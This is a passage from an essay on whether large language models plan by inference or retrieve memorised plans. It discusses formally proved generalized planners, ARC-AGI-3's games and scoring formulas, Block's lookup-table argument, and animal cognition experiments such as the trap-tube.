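In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to write programs instead of single plans. Each program takes any problem in a domain and returns a plan for it, and the model also had to prove that the program always works.

The researchers first automatically convert the PDDL rules into Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They also specify which problems count as valid. In Spanner, for example, every nut must start out loose. GPT-5.6 Sol then writes the program and a proof that, for every valid problem, each action in the resulting plan is possible when its turn comes and the last one reaches the goal. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions.

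The model produced a program and a valid proof for 12 of 13 common benchmark domains. Earlier automatic methods had managed this only in simple cases, such as Logistics with a single vehicle. Stein and colleagues have ruled out recall of particular plans more firmly than any test on a finite set of problems could. Their result also answers part of the recipe objection, because a proof has to connect the recipe to the preconditions and effects of each action. But the domains were public and researchers had already published working strategies for them, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have recalled the strategy and worked out only the proof.

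### Weaker results from smaller models and new domains

Other recent experiments found much less planning ability. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved at most 20% of Blocksworld problems with 30 blocks. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, a model's success on short Blocksworld problems fell from 67.5% to 40% as the researchers renamed more of the predicates. However, they limited its output to 2,048 tokens, which left little space for reasoning. A small model in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) solved no problems in two domains absent from its fine-tuning. The claim that models can plan from rules therefore applies only to the largest reasoning models with high output limits.

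Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues come closer to testing the missing case, since two of their five domains were new. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to return a complete plan. When models acted one step at a time, the best result was 40%.

That drop suggests that the models are weak at means-end inference. A model acting step by step can work out the whole plan first and then carry it out, so with enough steps allowed it should never do worse than when it plans everything in advance. The models mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failed attempts ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. They also recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks as impossible. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old, so stronger models might well do better on the same tasks.

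## The view that only quick learning of unprepared-for games counts

The eight rule sets in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment were public, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have seen a method for solving each domain during training. François Chollet and his ARC Prize Foundation hold that a high score shows general ability only if neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for the task and the system learns it about as quickly as a person would. By this standard, possible exposure in training is enough to invalidate the test. Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT and his colleagues reached a similar position from research on how people learn.

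### Skill that training data can buy

Chollet (2019) set out the argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A system's skill at a task depends on what it already knew and how much it practiced, and developers control both. They can write a solution into the program, or supply so many examples that everything in the test resembles one of them. Chollet says they can "buy" as much skill as they want. For example, a table that stored the best move for every chess position would play perfectly but be useless at anything else.

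Chollet therefore proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gets out of its existing knowledge and its experience. Leaving out some weights, the measure for one task is

skill × GD / (P + E)

and the overall figure averages this over a range of tasks and over the ways a system might train for each. P is the part of the solution that the system had at the start, and E is the useful information it takes in while learning. GD, the generalization difficulty, starts from the shortest program that handles the training cases. It is the amount that someone would have to add to this program before it could also handle the test, as a fraction of the whole solution.

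Suppose a system is trained on thousands of Blocksworld problems. The standard method of unstacking everything first is a very short program that solves them all. It also solves the test problems, so generalization difficulty (GD) is close to zero, and even a perfect result adds almost nothing to the system's score.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. As a practical substitute, Chollet proposes testing for developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developers. Developers who have seen the test can pass on their own understanding of it, for instance by choosing helpful training examples. Under his guidelines, a benchmark should also list the prior knowledge it assumes, limit practice, and suit people as well as machines. He suggested meeting these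 guidelines with interactive tests and unseen variants of existing games.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence. A test of planning needs only the second, weaker claim.

### The novel-games proposal

The fullest case from cognitive science is *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Tenenbaum and Chollet. A world model is an internal representation of an environment's objects, rules and causes that lets an agent work out what would happen if it acted. Many AI researchers test whether a system has learned such a model from a large body of data. Ying and colleagues want to know how fast it can build one for an environment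 it has never encountered, a process they call world model induction.

They describe the process with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) · P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) · …

Here e is what the player has observed, Ω₁ is a model of this particular world, and Ω₂ and the levels above it are more general knowledge. A mental map of New York belongs to Ω₁, and a sense of how solid objects behave belongs higher up. Suppose a player sees one grey block fall. The rules "grey blocks fall" and "only this block falls" explain the observation equally well, so P(e | Ω₁) is the same for both. But in general experience, similar objects usually behave alike, so P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) is higher for the first rule. This lets people learn a game from very few observations. They also choose informative actions, such as dropping a second grey block.

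Under this proposal, a good game hides some of its rules, object properties or goals, and differs enough from chess, Go or the Atari classics that no online guide applies. Its later levels should add new objects or change the rules, so the player has to keep revising their model of the game. Some games should share an underlying principle, such as gravity, to test whether learning one speeds up learning another.

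Ordinary people must also find the game intuitive. Designers could invent arbitrary mechanics forever, but a game that baffles everyone provides no human standard for comparison. Finally, the games should vary in what players must learn and how they learn it. Some should involve other players with their own beliefs and aims, and some should come with instructions or demonstrations while others offer neither.

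No game stays novel once systems have practised on it, so Ying and colleagues want a process that keeps producing new ones. They would measure learning by giving a system a fixed number of attempts, or by counting how many it needs to reach average human performance. They would follow the example of a 2021 study from Tenenbaum's laboratory that plotted levels passed against steps taken. People in that study learned the games within minutes and explored mainly the parts of the screen that mattered, while a standard trial-and-error learning program moved all over the screen.

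The authors concede that a system might adapt quickly without any world model, by generalising from very varied training. They call this an open empirical question. If a system can do this, a quick win at a new game would be good evidence of adaptation but weaker evidence of means-end inference. They also don't know how far success in games carries over to the real world.

### A game with no instructions

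In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, were static puzzles in which the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule connecting them. The foundation believes that leading models have since trained on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last action or select one of the 4,096 cells, though each game allows only some of these actions. An action may set off a brief animation, and then nothing moves until the next action, so the player can think for as long as it likes.

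The prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't explain how anything works or what winning looks like.

In a game called ls20, the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a matching object, changing the symbol several times on the way. A newcomer must find out what the keys do, notice that the symbol can change, guess that the goal is to match it to the object, and then plan a route that makes the right changes. The foundation calls these four parts exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, and a single score covers all of them.

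Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, which a player pressing random keys sometimes finishes. In ls20 the chance of this is 1 in 355. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The dynamics learned in level 2 still apply in level 5, but the sequence of moves that won level 2 is no use there.

An in-house studio designed the games by hand. Playing them requires only what the foundation calls core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The studio also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set, and checked this partly by comparing the lengths of programs that solve the games. It threw out levels that random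 play won too often, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 outside the tutorials.

The foundation published only 25 of the games. It uses another 55 to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the last 55 for a prize competition. The hidden games are harder and use different mechanics by design, so studying the public ones should help only a little. Official scores come only from hidden games, and the foundation tries to exclude systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. This policy applies Chollet's developer-aware generalization, but it depends on the foundation being able to tell what a company has trained its model on.

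### People as the standard of comparison

The foundation tested its candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid players $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and they got through about nine games on average. Each person had one attempt at a game and received the same information as the models. A game entered the set only if at least two of about ten people completed every level.

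ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means only that at least one person finished each game, and that a player who matches the human baseline gets full marks by definition. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, an ARC Prize study from April 2026, found that 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games ended in a complete win. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

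The baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the players who completed it. If an even number of players completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. Because this excludes people who got stuck, the baseline on hard levels comes from a small and fairly able group. For example, only two of the twelve people who tried sp80 finished its last level, so the baseline there is the higher of their two counts.

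The standard was stricter at launch, when The Decoder, a news site, reported that it was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April the foundation switched to the median, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the best count out of reach however well someone played afterwards. If the second-best player on a level took 10 actions and the median player took 15, someone who also took 15 would have scored 44% on that level under the old rule and would score 100% under the new one. But ARC Prize says that this and another small change together affect total scores by about half a percentage point.

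### The scoring formulas

Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the AI system took. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

and an unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%. The maximum prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text gives 115%, in line with the official documentation.)

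Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is

(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and it cannot exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels. A system that finishes four of five levels can therefore get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%, however brilliantly it plays them. The final result is the average over all games.

The technical report lists these scores at release, on the 55 games used for testing commercial models:

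| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |

For scale, a model that finished only the tutorial in a five-level game, at human pace, would score 6.7% on that game. If it did this in four of the 55 games and scored zero in the other 51, its total would be about 0.5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the best classical planner when a file stated every rule and the goal, but scored almost nothing when it had to discover them. Defenders of this view consider the second result the informative one. But the low score could reflect difficulty discovering the rules as much as difficulty planning.

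The score also did not last. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored close to 100% in one of the foundation's two set-ups.

### Why the number of actions matters

Counting actions may seem odd in a test of planning. The plan validator VAL accepts valid plans of any length. An ordinary planner may examine a huge number of states before finding a plan, but nobody concludes from this that it can't plan.

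A planner uses a model of the world to search for a solution before acting. In the three-action world, it can rule out starting with action a without trying it, whereas a player who tries it has lost. The ARC-AGI-3 score reflects this distinction because it counts only moves in the game, not thinking. It measures how much experience a system needed, and the foundation reports the cost of computing separately.

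Without a count of actions, blind persistence would look like planning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on an early competition won by a program called StochasticGoose, which learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often. It finished 18 levels in 255,964 actions. Another program, which explored by building a map of the screens it had seen, finished 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. A third entry, which combined a language model with a specially designed notation, finished only 5 levels but used only 11,890 actions, and it scored 8.04%. Ranking by finished levels alone would have reversed the order of the last two.

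A low action count is good evidence that a system isn't relying on trial and error. A high count is harder to interpret because it mixes exploration with execution. A player might experiment for a long time and then carry out a perfect plan, or understand the game at once and plan badly. When the rules are known from the start, there is nothing to explore, so efficiency depends only on the length of the plan. Gemini 3 Pro's plans for the harder Blocksworld problems are typically 25–35% longer than the shortest plans, so they would earn only 55–64% under the squared formula if the shortest plans were the baseline. That penalty is reasonable for measuring elegance but heavy for testing whether the model can plan at all.

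The score also omits much of what Chollet's definition includes. His formula divides by everything a system knew beforehand as well as what it learns on the task, whereas h/a counts only actions within the game. A model trained on a million similar games gets the same score as one trained on none if they take the same number of actions. The score therefore measures skill-acquisition efficiency only if the games are unlike anything in training, and h/a doesn't measure whether they are.

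### Slow success and the squared ratio

The foundation's reason for squaring is that, with the plain ratio, a system that needs twice as many actions as people would still get 50%, which it considers too generous. In a forum post, momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that this punishes below-human play for no good reason and makes the score nearly binary. The objection is easiest to judge with some imaginary players of a five-level game:

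| Player | Plain ratio | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes all five levels at human pace | 100% | 100% |
| Finishes four levels at human pace | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Finishes all five with twice the actions | 50% | 25% |
| Finishes three levels at human pace | 40% | 40% |
| Finishes all five with five times the actions | 20% | 4% |
| Finishes only the tutorial, at human pace | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Squaring changes how players rank. A player who wins the whole game with twice the usual number of actions ranks below one who never gets past level 3, and a player who wins it with five times the usual number ranks below one who finishes only the tutorial. Anyone interested in whether a system can work out a winning plan would rank the winners higher, so the squared score can hide slow but real competence. Publishing the number of levels finished alongside the score would solve most of the problem.

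Squaring didn't hide much at launch, however. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, so any completed level has an unsquared ratio of at least about 0.2. Squaring can therefore shrink a score by a factor of five at most. Without squaring, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.50% would have been no more than about 2.5%.

momom2 is on firmer ground about the human figure. Reading from the published graphs, with help from an AI model, the post puts the average person's score at between 40% and 80%, not 100%. Even the bottom of that range is 80 times the best launch score, so the foundation's slogan exaggerated a gap that was still very large.

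The limit on actions may hide more than the squaring does. The foundation introduced it because long runs cost tens of thousands of dollars, and argues that it makes a negligible difference because very slow levels score almost nothing anyway. This holds for a system that is equally slow on every level. But a system might use six times the human number of actions experimenting in the tutorial, then play the other four levels at human pace. The formula alone would give it 93.5%, but it would get zero if being stopped in the tutorial ends its game.

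How often this happens is unclear. The foundation had expected AI systems to go through a stage of solving games with far more actions than people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that brute-force programs still do this, but that leading models tend either to fail or, once they grasp the mechanics, to play about as efficiently as people. If so, there are few slow successes for the squared ratio to hide. But the limit on actions could account for part of this pattern, because a model that would have won with six times the human number of actions is recorded as a failure.

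## The view that scores alone cannot separate inference from retrieval

Two systems can give the same answers on every test but reach them in different ways. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore doubt that a score alone can show whether a system plans. This doubt applies whether the score measures how much performance drops after a renaming, how many new problems the system solves or how many actions it takes in a game. Their arguments predate language models. The best known comes from a thought experiment about conversation, and the most practical ones come from experiments in which apes and crows try to get food out of a tube.

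### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds sensible conversations without any intelligence. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing every one in which one side's remarks make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it keeps only the conversations that match the whole exchange so far and picks again.

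Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it.

The same trick works for planning, at least in principle. Suppose a table contains every planning problem that fits on ten pages, with a valid plan beside each one or a note that none exists. A machine that looks up the problem and prints the entry would get full marks on Mystery Blocksworld and on any domain invented later whose problems fit the page limit. For a game without instructions, the table would list every possible sequence of screens and key presses so far, with the next key to press, so the machine could play without ever working out what any action does.

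Block himself considered the objection that such tables are absurdly large, using a rough figure of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of entries at 10^400 even for 100-word conversations. Block answered the objection by arguing that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute.

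But physical possibility matters when interpreting a real test result. For worlds like the three-action one, the size of the table is easy to calculate. An action either requires a given fact or doesn't, and it adds the fact, deletes it or leaves it unchanged. That makes six possibilities for each combination of action and fact, so there are 6^(f × a) ways to write the rules for a world with f facts and a actions.

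With four facts and three actions, there are about 2.2 billion possible worlds. If the starting state and goal are always the same, a laptop could store a plan for every one of them, including those nobody has looked at. With ten facts and five actions, there are about 8 × 10^38 worlds. Treating worlds that differ only in the names of their facts and actions as the same divides this number by at most 435 million, which still leaves more than 10^30, too many for any computer to store a plan for each.

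A large space of worlds therefore rules out a complete table, but not shortcuts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. Many rules have no such limit, such as unstacking everything first, which solves infinitely many Blocksworld problems. A generator could likewise produce 10^38 different worlds that can all be solved with one simple trick, so the number of worlds is a poor guide to how much planning they require.

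Block also described a machine that combined a small store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. This hybrid is closer than the giant table to how critics suspect language models work. Millière and Buckner write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that GPT-4 can seem like a thought experiment made real.

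In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion from the table and argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. In planning, one such fault would be easy to find, because the table fails on any problem even slightly longer than its longest entry. This is a good reason to test systems on problems much larger than those in their training. But failure on huge problems wouldn't by itself show that a system uses a table, since people also fail if a problem is long enough.

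Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to keep search from exploding as problems grow. The table fails this requirement because its size explodes. Block answered that the requirement concerns how a system works inside, so accepting it means accepting his point. He added that people may merely postpone the explosion long enough to get by. The same is true of classical planners such as LAMA.

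### Crows and the trap-tube

Psychologists who study animals can't ask their subjects how they solved a problem, so they use transfer tests. One of the best known is the trap-tube, in which an animal has to get food out of a transparent horizontal tube without letting it fall through a hole into a trap.

*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes how researchers kept finding simple rules that would solve the trap-tube task. In the original version, capuchin monkeys used a stick to push food through a tube with a trap in the middle. They could succeed by following a rule about distance, such as always inserting the stick at the end farther from the food. Researchers working with chimpanzees therefore moved the trap to one side and put the food in the middle. An animal could still succeed by always pushing the food away from the trap, and chimpanzees tended to do this even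 when the trap was upside down and could not catch anything.

The upside-down trap is a weaker test than it looks, because even an animal that understood the tube perfectly would lose nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, and so would have no reason to change its habits. Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, call the usual control conceptually flawed. They gave eight rooks a tube with two traps, which seven quickly solved, and followed it with a series of new tasks.

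New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, went further. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reports that three of six crows learned the basic task and still solved it when researchers removed irrelevant clues, such as a blue rim around the hole. These three also passed the upside-down tube test. They then solved the trap-table, which looks completely different but also requires them to avoid pulling food into a hole. Apes often struggle with this transfer.

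But the same crows failed when the tube had two holes and only one of them had a base, so that only one worked as a trap. They seem to have learned to keep food away from holes. This rule was abstract enough to carry over from a tube to a table, but it didn't explain why a hole with a base was worse than one without. If the researchers had stopped at the trap-table, the crows' success would have looked like an understanding of falling objects.

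These tasks have close parallels in tests of AI planning. Removing the blue rim is a little like renaming a block, and the trap-table is like a domain with the same structure and a new story. The two-hole tube is like a domain with a changed rule, so the old recipe no longer applies.

### A rule that fits any single test

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli thinks the usual kind of experiment can't solve this problem. An animal can't apply an idea like gravity to a tube unless it first perceives the tube, the hole and the way food moves. Once it has learned how these visible things go together, that knowledge is enough to produce the right behaviour. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, calls this the Asymmetric Dependency Problem, because the deeper idea depends on the visible regularities but not the other way round. A rule about visible features would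 therefore have predicted the same success on any test the animal passes.

The rule can be flexible. Povinelli points out that a chimpanzee who has learned to crack a pecan isn't confused by a walnut. Testing an animal with objects it has never seen therefore does little to separate inference from retrieval, because the animal can apply what it has learned about similar objects.

He and Ty Henley illustrate the problem with an experiment on seven chimpanzees, in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences* (2020). A rope ran around a peg on a sliding block that carried food. When the rope was a closed loop, pulling either strand brought the food closer. When the rope was untied, pulling one end dragged it off the peg, so the chimpanzee had to pull both ends together. All seven succeeded every time with the loop, and five had mastered the untied rope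 by the fourth trial.

The animals could do this without understanding how force passes through a rope, by learning the much simpler rule that the block moves when they pull two lengths but not when they pull one. Povinelli and Henley say that even a perfect record from the first trial wouldn't have changed their minds, because these animals had nearly twenty years of experience with ropes, strings, sticks and hooks.

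They also object to how researchers choose new tasks. A task has to be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it and strange enough that familiarity can't explain success, but nobody has a principled way to find the right balance. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 face the same difficulty, because they want games that feel intuitive but are unlike any existing game. A system might succeed at such a game with the help of the same familiar regularities that make it playable.

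Povinelli's argument is less damaging to claims about planning than to claims about understanding gravity. A crow that knows only that food disappears into holes can still use that rule to work out which way to pull. This would be means-end inference from an incomplete set of rules. Povinelli describes a chimpanzee reaching for a coconut as a mind "rapidly updating the possible consequences of innumerable plans". He questions what the animal's ideas are about, whereas a test of planning examines how a system gets from the rules to the plan. Planning tests still face a problem with the same structure, since some stored rule could always explain a single success.

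### Batteries of varied tests

The natural reply is to use many different tests, because a rule made to fit one will usually fail in another, as happened with the distance rule in the trap-tube. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) reports a set of tasks in which crows could raise the water level in a tube by dropping in objects. The crows preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones and a high water level to a low one. They failed when they had to take account of the tube's width and when a U-shaped apparatus gave misleading clues about cause and effect. Someone could invent a separate rule for each of the four successes, but would then have to explain how the crows had learned all four. We also learn much more from the pattern of successes and failures than from a single pass.

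Taylor recommends making the steps between tests small. An animal might first have to infer where a hidden object is, then that a hidden person moved something, and finally that gravity did, all in very similar set-ups. Success on the easier steps would show that a later failure wasn't due to the apparatus. The apparatus can matter a lot, since animals did much better with the trap-tube when they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away.

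Larger collections of tests do not persuade Povinelli and Henley. They reject the argument that deeper understanding is the simpler explanation, because an animal with that understanding would also need the rules about visible features. If those rules are enough to explain the behavior, adding understanding only makes the explanation more complicated.

This reply works for one test but less well for a large battery. A separate rule for each of a thousand planning domains makes a very long list, while a general procedure that reads each domain's rules and searches for a plan stays the same length however many domains there are. The opponent could shorten the list with a broader rule that covers many domains, but as the rule gets broader, it becomes harder to distinguish from the planning ability it was supposed to replace.

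Psychologists often treat simple learned associations as the default explanation, to be accepted unless someone refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* disputes this, because the statistical reasons for favouring a null hypothesis don't apply to a choice between two theories of how a mind works. Retrieval shouldn't be the default explanation in AI either.

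Povinelli and Henley also demand that anyone who tests for a higher ability propose a mechanism that could produce it, and Salay (2022) accepts this demand in *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley Challenge*. AI researchers are better placed to do this than people who study crows, because they can record everything that happens inside a model, even if they can't yet understand most of it.

### Failures with incidental causes

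So far the worry has been about undeserved success, but a capable system can also fail. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do in good conditions, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A student may do well in an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly. Chaz Firestone (2020) uses this distinction in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* to ask when a machine's strange mistakes reveal a deep difference from people and when they are superficial.

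Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that AI researchers usually apply the distinction only to a model's successes, which they readily explain away, and treat its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability. The paper describes three kinds of incidental cause that can make a competent model fail.

A model may score badly on an unfamiliar task because the task requires some unrelated skill. For example, language models could solve puzzles in which one string of letters changes into another and the solver has to make the same change to a new string. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet,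 which models did badly without a tool. Obfuscated planning domains raise the same issue, because a model has to copy long random strings as well as plan.

Reasoning models can also fail a problem when they have too few tokens to work through it, then solve the same problem with a higher limit. A score obtained with a limit of 2,048 tokens, as in some of the Blocksworld experiments, may therefore reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

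The third cause is interference inside the model. Researchers have trained small networks to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network first memorises the examples, then develops a general method that works. It still gets new sums wrong until further training removes the memorised answers, which interfere with the method.

Scores are also hard to compare between people and models, because researchers often give human subjects instructions and practice that the models don't get. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study of nested sentences in which people had beaten language models. The models matched or beat them once the prompt included a few examples.

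All this could be used to excuse any failure. The remedy is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Valmeekam and colleagues did this by giving GPT-4 a key to the disguised names and, separately, by letting it correct its plans up to 15 times. Neither helped much, which makes an incidental cause less likely. A skill also counts as incidental only if it is separate from planning. Copying a 16-character code is separate, but working out which facts hold after an action is part of planning. Lost memory of earlier moves is a less clear case, because the answer depends on which parts of a system are being tested.

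Millière and Rathkopf conclude that success and failure both provide evidence, which later findings can overturn, and that looking inside the model is the most direct way to check for an incidental cause. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against treating any single test as decisive.

### How much a result should change the odds

Evidence can be useful without being decisive. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

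odds after = odds before × P(result | inference) / P(result | retrieval)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system that plans by inference solves a given problem 80% of the time, whether the domain is renamed or new. Suppose also that a system that retrieves plans solves it 40% of the time in a renamed domain, because it sometimes recognises the original, but 2% of the time in a new one.

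| Result | If inference | If retrieval | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a renamed domain | 80% | 40% | inference, 2 to 1 |
| Success in a new domain | 80% | 2% | inference, 40 to 1 |
| Failure in a renamed domain | 20% | 60% | retrieval, 3 to 1 |
| Failure in a new domain | 20% | 98% | retrieval, 4.9 to 1 |

Someone who began with even odds would think inference about 67% likely after a success in the renamed domain and about 98% likely after a success in the new one. A failure would instead lower the probability from 50% to 25% in the renamed domain and 17% in the new one. With these numbers, success in the new domain is by far the most informative result. Failure there is weaker evidence because a system that infers still fails one time in five.

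Incidental obstacles make failure even weaker evidence of retrieval. If an awkward interface cuts the success rate of inference in the new domain from 80% to 30%, a failure favours retrieval by only 1.4 to 1, while a success still favours inference by 15 to 1. Passing a hard test with a clumsy set-up can therefore be good evidence of ability, even though failing it is very poor evidence of inability.

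How strongly a success favours inference depends mainly on the 2% chance that retrieval would succeed, which is the number researchers know least about. If training on similar worlds raised it to 20%, a success would favour inference by only 4 to 1. With a complete lookup table, as in Block's argument, retrieval would succeed at least as often as inference, so a success would not favour inference at all.

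Povinelli is right that some stored rule would always have predicted the result as well as understanding does. But a critic who chooses the rule after seeing the result will naturally pick one that fits. Before the test, that rule was one of many the system might have learned, so it should start with low odds. The broader hypothesis that the system has learned some rule starts with better odds, but most such rules would not have predicted the result.

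The ratios from several problems can be multiplied only if, under each explanation, success on one doesn't change the probability of success on another. If two new domains met this condition, success in both would favour inference by 1,600 to 1. Fifty problems from the same domain don't meet it, because a single stored recipe might solve them all. Domains that require different methods come much closer, which is the statistical reason to test across varied domains.

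Combining different kinds of test can also help. If a system succeeds in the renamed domain but fails in the new one, the two results together favour retrieval over inference by about 2.5 to 1.

The sceptics are right that the scores don't supply the percentages in the table, but researchers can estimate them by testing systems whose workings they already know. An ordinary planner scores the same before and after renaming. Huang and colleagues' small fine-tuned model, which clearly relied on recall, scored 0% on disguised Blocksworld. That figure is probably too low for a frontier model that relied on recall, because it would have far more material to draw on.

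Real systems may also mix inference and retrieval, for instance by retrieving the outline of a plan and working out the details. The ratio would then have to compare particular mixtures, and a single success would be weak evidence of which parts of the plan the system had worked out.

### Retrieving a method instead of a plan

Even perfect knowledge of what happens inside a model might not settle whether to call the process planning. Suppose a model has learned from its training text how to search backwards from a goal. In a new domain, it retrieves this method, but not a plan, and applies the method to the actions listed.

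The case for calling this means-end inference is that almost nobody invents their own methods. A child who learned long division at school still has to work out the answer to a new division problem. People accept that LAMA plans, even though its programmers gave it its search method. Despite his lookup-table argument, Block accepts that a machine with built-in general principles of problem-solving would have intelligence of its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped produce it.

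Networks that learn modular addition illustrate the difference between retrieval and inference, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses them to answer the charge that language models merely memorise. These networks acquire both memorised answers and a general method from training, but only the method works for sums that weren't in the training data. Millière and Rathkopf add that such a method should be judged by whether it is robust and general, and doesn't have to resemble the human one.

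The case against begins with another of Block's examples, in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Jones has retrieved a method and applied it correctly, but he hasn't worked out anything about chess.

Jones's method is also general, since it would work in a new board game if he could find two experts. So generality can't be the whole test. Jones still fails the test because he never considers what a move would do, which someone searching backwards from checkmate has to do.

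Chollet's theory gives a different reason for withholding credit, because a planning method that developers supplied adds nothing to a system's skill-acquisition efficiency. He can accept that such a system plans and, without contradiction, deny that its planning shows much intelligence.

The disagreement mostly disappears if the question is whether a system's choice of actions depends on what those actions do. By that test, searching backwards from the goal counts as planning, wherever the system learned to do it. Following a recipe such as putting every block on the table does not, because a system can do so without checking whether unstacking is still harmless. A large collection of such recipes could look like planning until the system met a world that none of them fitted. A system may be able to plan without being able to invent a new method for that world.

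## Whether a renamed or altered domain is a new one

The easiest way to make a new test world is to take an existing domain and replace its names or change one of its rules. Either change can cause a system that has memorised a particular plan to fail. But a system may have stored something more general than a plan, in which case the renamed or altered domain may not be new to it.

### The disguised transport problem of 1998

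The first International Planning Competition, in 1998, included a domain called Mystery, in which a typical fact was that rest craves flounder. Mystery is a disguised transport problem, which Long and Fox (2000) decode in *Automatic Synthesis and use of Generic Types in Planning*. Pleasures such as rest are robots, and foods such as flounder are locations. "Craves" means that something is at a location, "eats" means that one location is accessible from another, and "feast" is the action of moving.

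The disguise could affect the programmers but not their planners. According to ICAPS's *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, contestants had two or three days for last-minute tuning in the first round, and anyone who spotted a delivery problem could have added tricks for deliveries. A language model has learned what the words mean, so the disguise now affects the program too.

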